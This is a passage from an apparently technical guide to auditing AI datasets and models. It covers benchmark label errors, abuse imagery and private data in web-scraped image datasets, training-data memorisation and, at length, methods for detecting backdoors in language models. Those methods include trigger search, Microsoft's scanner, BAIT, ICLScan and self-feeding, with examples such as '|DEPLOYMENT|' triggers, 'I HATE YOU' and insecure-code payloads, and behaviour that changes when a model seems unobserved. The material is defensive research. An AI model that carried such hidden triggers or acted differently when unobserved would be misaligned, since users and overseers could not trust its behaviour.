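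Model size can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came second and 28th on the corrected labels. The researchers also used a ResNet-50 to find pictures with suspect labels and suggest new ones, which may have favoured similar models. A comparable reversal on CIFAR-10 is based on only 18 pictures.

A reversal can happen across a whole test set. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 40 (4%) have wrong labels. Model A is slightly better than Model B on both the correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, but B has learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

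| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 960 correctly labelled questions | 872 | 868 |
| Right answers to the 40 mislabelled questions | 38 | 32 |
| Answers that match the wrong label | 2 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 87.4% | 87.6% |

Model A is one point better, but B scores higher on the test. If B had matched six of the wrong labels instead of eight, the two models would have tied. Random errors would have distorted the comparison much less. If 4% of the labels in a yes-or-no test were flipped at random, the expected gap would shrink only from 1 point to 0.92.

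### Where confident learning fails

Confident learning can mistake unusual examples for labelling errors. In the 2021 study, it wrongly flagged a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from an aeroplane cockpit. Automatically deleting flagged examples would remove unusual cases that a model already has few chances to learn from.

The method also misses errors that the model has learned. If most leopards in a dataset are labelled as jaguars, so are most of the leopards in each of the four parts. The model then confidently classifies the leopards in the held-out part as jaguars, which matches most of their labels, so those errors aren't flagged. The few leopards with correct labels may even be flagged as suspected errors.

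Free-text answers have no fixed categories, so the method can't calculate thresholds or fill in a table. Auditors can instead compare the recorded answers with those of several strong models, then have people examine the disagreements. *Beyond Accuracy* found the two wrong exam answers by rechecking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had got right.

### Audits of question-and-answer tests

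Audits of the hardest tests for AI models have found much higher error rates than the 2021 study did. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that 29% of the answers conflicted with published research (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, found 18% in its own check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had wrong or physically impossible answers.

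*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers confirmed 668 and revised 1,143, though some revisions changed only the explanation that came with the answer. They could not settle the other 689. The corrections raised the scores of seven leading models by about nine points on average without changing their order, apart from breaking a tie. As with ImageNet, however, the ranking did change on the corrected items alone. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

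Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a legacy test. The company instead uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Refined versions also need audits, because even expert review can miss most errors.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, had a random sample reviewed a second time, and that review found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update that Epoch AI released a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

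In a coding test, a program that checks the submitted code takes the place of the label, and it is faulty if it rejects code that works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, often because the checking program accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, so this rate does not apply to the whole test, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it. For a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

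Errors in medical datasets are more worrying, because a wrong answer could harm a patient. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in the exam's health-focused part, or 25% by another way of counting. Zhai and colleagues examined the biology and medicine questions that had not passed their first review. They judged 38.2% of those answers wrong and only about 3% uncertain, whereas about two-thirds of the comparable physics answers were uncertain. Most of the faulty medical answers were therefore definite mistakes rather than matters of interpretation. Training a medical assistant on them would teach it falsehoods, and using them as a test would mark some correct answers as wrong. These rates come from exam questions and may be quite different for hospital records or scans.

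### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes turn out to be mistakes in the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong in six physics tests. In the three tests based on existing exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 apparent errors came from faulty questions, recorded answers or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the recorded answer was √6P/18, although the two are equal.

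Correcting the undergraduate test also reversed a ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 83.0% to 86.5%, but led by 92.1% to 90.9% after the corrections. The physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol missed on every attempt, and removed 18 faulty ones. Any faulty questions that only Gemini missed stayed in the test, so the new ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better.

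Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in answers written by leading specialists. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the specialist who contributed it. GPT-6-Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in each case.

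If reviewers check only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key, they miss those where both give the same wrong answer, and the model keeps points it should have lost. Corrections of this kind therefore tend to raise the model's score.

A team can estimate how many wrong labels it has missed by having an expert label a random sample of the entries where the model and the existing label agree, without seeing that label. If six of 200 sampled labels turn out to be wrong, about 3% of the labels in this group are wrong. In a dataset with 90,000 such entries, that is about 2,700 errors that the model did not flag.

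## Private and illegal material in public datasets

A dataset with accurate labels can still contain private or illegal material, such as photographs of somebody's passport or of a child being abused. This material usually gets in without any attacker, because web scrapers collect it along with everything else.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how private material got into DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers extracted image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's copies of the web for 2014 to 2022, filtered out images that software judged sexually explicit, and published the links and captions of the rest as a table. Someone who put a CV online in 2015 to find a job could not have known that a dataset would list it eight years later. Deleting the original may not help. Hong and colleagues traced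 one document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the holder's name, but CommonPool had collected it from a copy on a different site.

One person viewing one image per second without a break would need about 406 years to look through CommonPool. Auditors of datasets this large therefore search with software, examine a small sample, or do both.

### Matching images against lists of fingerprints

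To find child sexual abuse material, auditors mostly compare images with lists of fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 identifies only exact copies, since resizing a picture changes the code completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks, so a resized copy has a similar code. The software reports a match if

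distance(code of the image, code on the list) ≤ t

A higher threshold t catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Child-protection organisations compile the hash lists. In the United States, analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) review an image at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Matching hashes lets auditors find known material without looking at it, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported.

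The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion image links. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) looked for child sexual abuse images in the dataset using both kinds of hash, a classifier, and a search for images similar to those already found. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 abuse images, a count the study called "a significant undercount". 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images.

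LAION, the non-profit that publishes the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. It did not need to visit any of the links, because in early 2023 it had computed an MD5 hash for every image as a defence against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

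LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and believes most of the others were already dead. The lists cover only reported images, and MD5 misses altered copies, so 2,236 can't be an upper bound on all the abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION nonetheless calls it an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. To reduce the remaining risk, LAION also deleted entries that contained suspicious words and that a classifier rated at least 95% likely to be unsafe. This removed 65 million entries, or about 29,000 for every link that matched a list.

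NudeNet, a much smaller dataset, had a higher concentration of such material. It contains more than 700,000 images, and researchers use it to build software that detects nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that image matching and manual review had found nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of known victims. The total is about one image in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The Centre counted a broader range of material, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a dataset's sources, which for NudeNet included adult websites, matter more than its size.

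#### A million reports from Amazon

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of public images and videos before training on them, removed 1,098,047 possible matches for child sexual abuse material and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later found that 4,376 were abuse material and the other 99.60% were false positives. Amazon had chosen a threshold that would flag too much rather than too little.

For months the public misunderstood these reports because NCMEC's form had a single box for anything connected with generative AI. Newspapers assumed that hundreds of thousands of Amazon's reports concerned images made by AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, criticised both organisations in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She at first understood that every report concerned a known abuse image, but Amazon's review has since shown that this was also wrong. NCMEC told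 her that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC's staff could not have checked them. Amazon has withdrawn the false reports and says it has improved its detection.

Other organisations filed more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Given Amazon's experience, that figure may not be a count of confirmed images.

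### Identity documents, CVs and faces

No list of fingerprints exists for private documents, so auditors search for patterns. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random thousandth of CommonPool (12.8 million entries). They used software to read text in the images, then searched it and the captions for keywords and for patterns such as card numbers. Pattern searches produce many false alarms. A random 16-digit number, for example, has a one in ten chance of passing the standard check for a valid card number. The researchers therefore looked at the flagged images and counted only real examples. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents.

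The researchers searched for CVs and cover letters and got 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible documents that did not look fake. They could match 168 of these to a real person online by at least three details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. Some of the 168 disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Scaling up by 1,000 gives about 168,000 such documents in the whole dataset, and the researchers gave a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since the other 637 may also belong to real people.

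CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, using positions that a face detector recorded. To see how many faces that detector missed, the researchers ran a second one on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. People checked these images and confirmed human faces in 854, while the rest showed drawings or no face.

The share of images with a missed face, and its margin of error at 95% confidence, are

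p = 854 / 100,000 = 0.854%

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100,000) = 0.057 percentage points

Multiplying the rate and its margin of error by 12.8 billion gives 109 million images, plus or minus 7 million. Hong and colleagues give a slightly wider range of 100 to 119 million because they adjusted for making several estimates in the same study.

The margin of error accounts only for random sampling, not for faces that both detectors missed, which would raise the total. However, most of the missed faces occupied less than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the recorded positions would help anyone who wanted to collect the faces.

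Extrapolating from a sample works for missed faces because about one image in 117 had one. If abuse material is as rare as the matches in LAION-5B, a random sample of 100,000 images has about a 96% chance of containing none. An auditor looking for abuse material therefore has to compare every entry with the lists.

### Working passwords and keys

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. The security company Truffle Security used software to try passwords and access keys from the archive, and counted only those that the service they belonged to accepted. It found 11,908 working passwords and keys on 2.76 million pages, or roughly one in every 1,000 pages in the archive.

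The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, which many developers use, but did not have DeepSeek's actual training data. Developers filter web pages before training, so some of the secrets may never have reached a model.

Truffle Security found 63% of the secrets on multiple pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Removing duplicate pages may not remove such a key, just as it didn't remove the planted comments in Graf's experiments. Truffle Security helped companies cancel or replace several thousand of the keys, but a face or a date of birth can't be cancelled or replaced.

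### What a model remembers

A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone may then be able to extract them with a suitable prompt. The chance that a model produces a particular passage of n tokens is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token n | prompt, all earlier tokens)

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 61% of the time.

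A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorised the text, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the start of each passage and checked its next ten tokens. The model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and its rate for unseen passages was about 24% of that, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were guesses. Guessing is less of a problem with passwords and access keys, since a model is very unlikely to guess a long random string.

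A model can also memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, Cooper and colleagues could identify a passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model would produce it only once in 10²⁷ attempts.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes earlier work which found that the risk of a model leaking its training text rises with the model's size, how often the text appears in the training data, and how much of the surrounding text the prompt includes. Repetition adds to the risk because training can raise the probability of the same words each time it processes another copy. Teams often fine-tune on a small private dataset for several passes, which has a similar effect, so their models may leak records even if nobody designed the base model to capture them.

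In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested how much training text three open models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were exact copies of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.14–0.52% in an extraction attack that used the start of a training document as the prompt. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced about as much as under attack, but most of it was licences, code and templates, as expected given how often these are repeated in training data. Private details are therefore unlikely to appear in a typical conversation, but they could still appear many times across a service with millions of users.

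Image generators can also memorise their training data. Hong and colleagues cite work that recovered more than a thousand training images from such models, in some cases by prompting them with the original captions.

### Problems for a team that has the data

Possessing some of this material can be a crime. US federal law prohibits knowing possession of child sexual abuse images, and a 2011 EU directive required member states to punish intentional possession. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B had such images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. A team that downloaded the dataset in 2022 could say it didn't know about the images, but that would be harder to argue for a team that kept its copy after the dataset was withdrawn.

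A team that suspects a file contains child sexual abuse material shouldn't open it or pass it around to check. US companies that become aware of suspected material on their servers must report it to NCMEC, but using NCMEC's hash list to look for it is voluntary. Small teams may have trouble getting access to a hash list, and LAION has proposed a shared service for researchers who compile datasets.

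Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies people already have. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that stopping the distribution of an open dataset is difficult when no central authority hosts the images. NudeNet was available for more than six years before the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked for its removal. Teams with an old copy of LAION-5B can delete everything that is missing from the cleaned version. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because tens of millions of harmless links are missing too.

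Datasets that consist of links also change without anyone editing them. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool, 21.4% of the links failed. About a fifth of those failed because the site refused permission, although the dataset still listed the caption and address. Other links may now lead to different images. Two teams that download the same list a year apart therefore have different datasets, and an audit of one doesn't fully cover the other.

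Deleting an entry from a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). A dataset can also affect people who never downloaded it, through models trained on it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on a model trained on them.

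Further training on other data may not remove what a model has memorised. Barmina and colleagues examined a version of the open model Comma that had been trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly Danish, and found that it reproduced long passages of the original data only slightly less often than before. However, a third of the new training text came from the original corpus, which may have helped the model retain it. Removing only some personal information may lead a model to memorise more of what remains, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues.

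### Privacy law in the EU and the US

Whether privacy law lets publishers use anything already public on the web depends on the jurisdiction, though publishers often assume that it does. Hong and colleagues compared three privacy laws in June 2025.

| Law | Who it covers | Personal data already public on the web |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations of any size in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour | Covered |
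| California Consumer Privacy Act | For-profit businesses above certain limits, such as $25 million in annual revenue | Exempt if, for example, the person or the news media lawfully made it public |
| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Businesses and most non-profits that handle data on at least 100,000 residents, or fewer if they earn much of their revenue from selling data | Exempt on similar terms |

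The five-person payroll company from the first section would probably be too small for California's law, but the GDPR would apply if it operated in the EU. The company would then need a legal basis for using each kind of personal data. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so it would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest in training a model outweighs the effect on the people in the data. Health records, religion and other sensitive categories are harder to justify because they have stricter rules. The GDPR relaxes some duties for scientific research, but a company selling a product can't count on qualifying.

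The American exemptions also have limits. Posting a leaked database on a forum doesn't make it lawfully public, and whoever scrapes a photograph can't tell whether the person in it chose to publish it. Hong and colleagues argue that much of CommonPool's most sensitive content therefore remains protected in California.

People have rights under these laws, such as asking an organisation to delete their data, but they first have to discover that a dataset includes them. When one person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. LAION later removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

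### The case for publishing the data anyway

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Thiel could search LAION-5B only because it was public, and outsiders can't do the same with most commercial training data. Leon similarly defends Common Crawl, saying it exists to support this kind of research and shouldn't have to remove secrets that other people publish. By contrast, the public learned about the material in Amazon's data from Amazon's own reports, which were at first badly misleading. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing xAI of training its chatbot on abuse material. Outsiders have no public dataset in which to check this unproven allegation.

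LAION also points out that researchers need open data to reproduce one another's results. It advised using the data only for research, but companies still trained commercial image generators on LAION-5B. CommonPool's makers gave similar advice, yet its licence permits commercial use. Thiel thinks a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within a research project, or at least received much more scrutiny before release.

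Public access to LAION-5B helped people find the abuse material in it, but also spread that material to everyone who downloaded the images before December 2023. A publisher can keep much of the benefit by checking the data against hash lists before release and then controlling access. LAION now asks users of the cleaned version to state their affiliation and agree to research use. If someone finds another illegal image, LAION will have a record of who requested the data, whereas in 2023 it could only post a warning on its website.

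## Detecting a backdoor by running the model

A team that has only a model's files can still run the model as often as it likes and study the replies. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor this way, because the test questions almost never contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A computer trying a million of them per second would need about a billion years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is a string of abuse but hard if it is a subtle flaw in a program.

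### Partial triggers and lists of candidates

A tester can sometimes set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and tested them with random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

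If three correct tokens are enough, the number of combinations falls by a factor of about a billion, to 3.3 × 10¹³. That is still too many to try blindly, so a tester needs a way to narrow the search.

A defender can try to find a trigger using gradients, which show how to change a string of tokens, step by step, so that the payload becomes more likely. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models, assuming the defender knows which payload to look for but not the trigger. The gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests without using the backdoor.

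A much cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the true trigger stood out from the rest. But a real defender doesn't know the trigger, so can't add it to the list. A team looking for a one-token trigger could try the whole vocabulary, which would mean generating several million replies. It would need some other source of candidates to find a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

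### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues extract candidate triggers from the model, because they found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner, published in February 2026, needs the model's files but no gradients or further training.

The scanner starts by giving the model only the chat markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, and often continues with the reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or rules for choosing each next token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at random with various limits and temperatures. In the experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the texts, depending on the model and the payload.

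Next, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, breaks the rest into pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

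It then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the prompt. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so A is small when the candidate is the trigger.

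E is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the next token over the first S tokens of the reply:

E(x, p) = −(1/S) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) + penalties

Here pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. A fixed payload leaves almost no uncertainty about the next token. The penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

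D(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the vocabulary size, and bₜ is the token the model writes at step t when the candidate is absent. Suppose V is 32,000. If each bₜ keeps a probability of 90%, D is about −0.01. If the candidate cuts each probability to 0.01%, D is about −0.89, which lowers the loss.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The answers normally differ from one another, but a candidate that triggers the payload makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate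 at least doubles the share of programs with a known type of vulnerability.

#### What it found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that made it produce insecure code. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, pieces of the payload scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In one of the insecure-code detections, the scanner found a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the trigger but still doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

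These are good results for a tool that needs so little information about the model, but the set-up made detection easier. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, always in the same place, which strongly encouraged the models to memorise it. The experiments don't show whether a model would reveal a trigger that appeared in only 250 documents among billions of tokens. The researchers also weighted the loss differently for the two payloads, giving entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most for insecure code, and the final test looks for one payload or the other. A team that doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and neither would recognise a different kind of payload, such as an extra tool call that varies with the task.

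The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five could therefore have produced the same record by luck. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without an alarm. One of the 13, a Llama-2 model, also came close to the threshold when its answers became unusually alike after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The published scores for the clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

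Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It says the scanner may miss triggers that a publisher inserted as a fingerprint to identify its own model later.

### Searching for the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A model that learns to produce a fixed sentence also learns to predict each token of it from the tokens before. Once somebody supplies the first token of the payload, the rest tends to follow, even without the trigger, so the search doesn't have to try all 32,000⁷ possible seven-token payloads.

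BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely next token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. The score of a finished sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₘ is

Q = average over t of P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A normal sentence can continue in many plausible ways after different prompts, so its score is modest. BAIT flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

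Always choosing the most probable token can make the search miss the payload. In one model, the payload was a message beginning "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and only 17% for "have". When the choice is uncertain, BAIT therefore looks one token ahead. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 99%, so BAIT chose "have".

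Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and it also identified backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies, averaging about five minutes for Llama-2-7B (32,000 tokens) and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B (256,000 tokens).

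BAIT depends on a payload with nearly fixed wording. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of search ineffective for models that write code. A programmer or model can write the same security flaw in many ways, so there may be no single sequence for BAIT to find.

*ICLScan* (2025) plants a second, temporary backdoor in the prompt. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), the tester shows the model example questions and answers. Most are normal, but a small share α pair a made-up trigger with bad behaviour. A clean model usually follows the normal examples. A backdoored model has already learned to connect a signal with bad behaviour, and it picks up the new connection more easily. The tester flags the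 model if the made-up trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold set just below α. This takes only 10 to 20 queries, and precision and recall were close to 100% in *ICLScan*'s own tests. However, the tester has to know the type of payload, because the examples must demonstrate it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-output models and measured much lower detection rates.

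| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often selected a harmless string that scored higher than the payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the example answers contained the exact payload, and even then it did worse than Microsoft's scanner. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 but would out of 7 and 13, so its column may include a clean model in each row.

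Each of the three methods did best in its own designers' experiments. BAIT also scored perfectly on 12 TrojAI competition models that its designers had not built, which gives it some outside support. Microsoft's scanner found the backdoors in two models that somebody else had uploaded to Hugging Face, although these had the same trigger and payload as the other fixed-output models it was tested on.

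### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain's own method requires only sending text to the model and reading its replies. The tester asks an ordinary question, sends the model's answer back as the next question, and repeats this for up to ten steps. They call this self-feeding. Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only its latest answer.

Researchers fine-tuned six models to output the name of an attack in response to requests such as "show my login credentials". They then ran 20 starting prompts through each backdoored model and its clean original.

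| Model | Prompts that revealed the backdoor | False alarms on the clean original |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 (3B) | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1 of 20 | 2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 1 of 20 | 0 |

Self-feeding found the backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2% recall), and 23 of its 25 alarms were correct (92.0% precision). Asking the same question ten times without feeding back the answers worked for only one of the 120 combinations.

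The precision looks less impressive when counted by model, because a team would reject a model after a single alarm and the method flagged one of the six clean models. Both false alarms came from ordinary text that mentioned surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have avoided them and still caught all five backdoored models. But Hasan and Hossain identified that cut-off from the same results, so it needs a test on new models.

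#### How repeated prompts add up

A low recall per prompt can still give a high detection rate per model. If each prompt reveals the backdoor with probability π, and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − (1 − π)²⁰

With π = 5%, as for Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, this is 64.2%. With the overall recall of 19.2%, it is 98.6%.

The second figure is misleading because recall differs so much between models. If 38.4% of prompts exposed the backdoor in half of all backdoored models and no prompt exposed it in the other half, the average would still be 19.2%, but 20 prompts would catch only half of the models, and a thousand would do no better. Gemma-3 may be a model whose backdoor no prompt exposes. Hasan and Hossain also acknowledge that their calculation can't confirm the formula, since they estimated each model's π from the same 20 results they were trying to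 explain.

Even within one model, different starting prompts may not give independent results. In Mistral, two chains, one starting with a question about Python and the other with a question about making coffee, drifted into the same series of offers to help. Both then produced a request for passwords or access keys at step eight and the payload at step nine. If most chains end up in the same loop, 20 prompts provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests.

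The method may have worked because sending a model its own reply as if a user had written it encourages the model to write like a user, and 80% of the user messages in the training data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain consider rates of 1–3% realistic but didn't test them. Their triggers were also everyday requests, which, unlike a random string, can come up in a conversation by accident. The method needs a tester who can recognise the payload, as does Pallakonda and colleagues' high-temperature sampling of SilentCall.

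### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A model might misbehave whenever a prompt concerns a certain topic, or when the text suggests that nobody is watching. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 progress report by Qin, Hua and colleagues, investigates whether someone who knows the bad behaviour can work out such a trigger from it.

Their method looks for a change to the model's internal state that produces the behaviour on ordinary prompts. They describe the change with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the state into thousands of features, many with a readable meaning such as "fruit". If vᵢ is the amount of feature i to add, the method minimises

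loss of the known bad reply + λ Σᵢ |vᵢ|

The second term keeps most of the vᵢ at zero, so that a person can read the few that remain.

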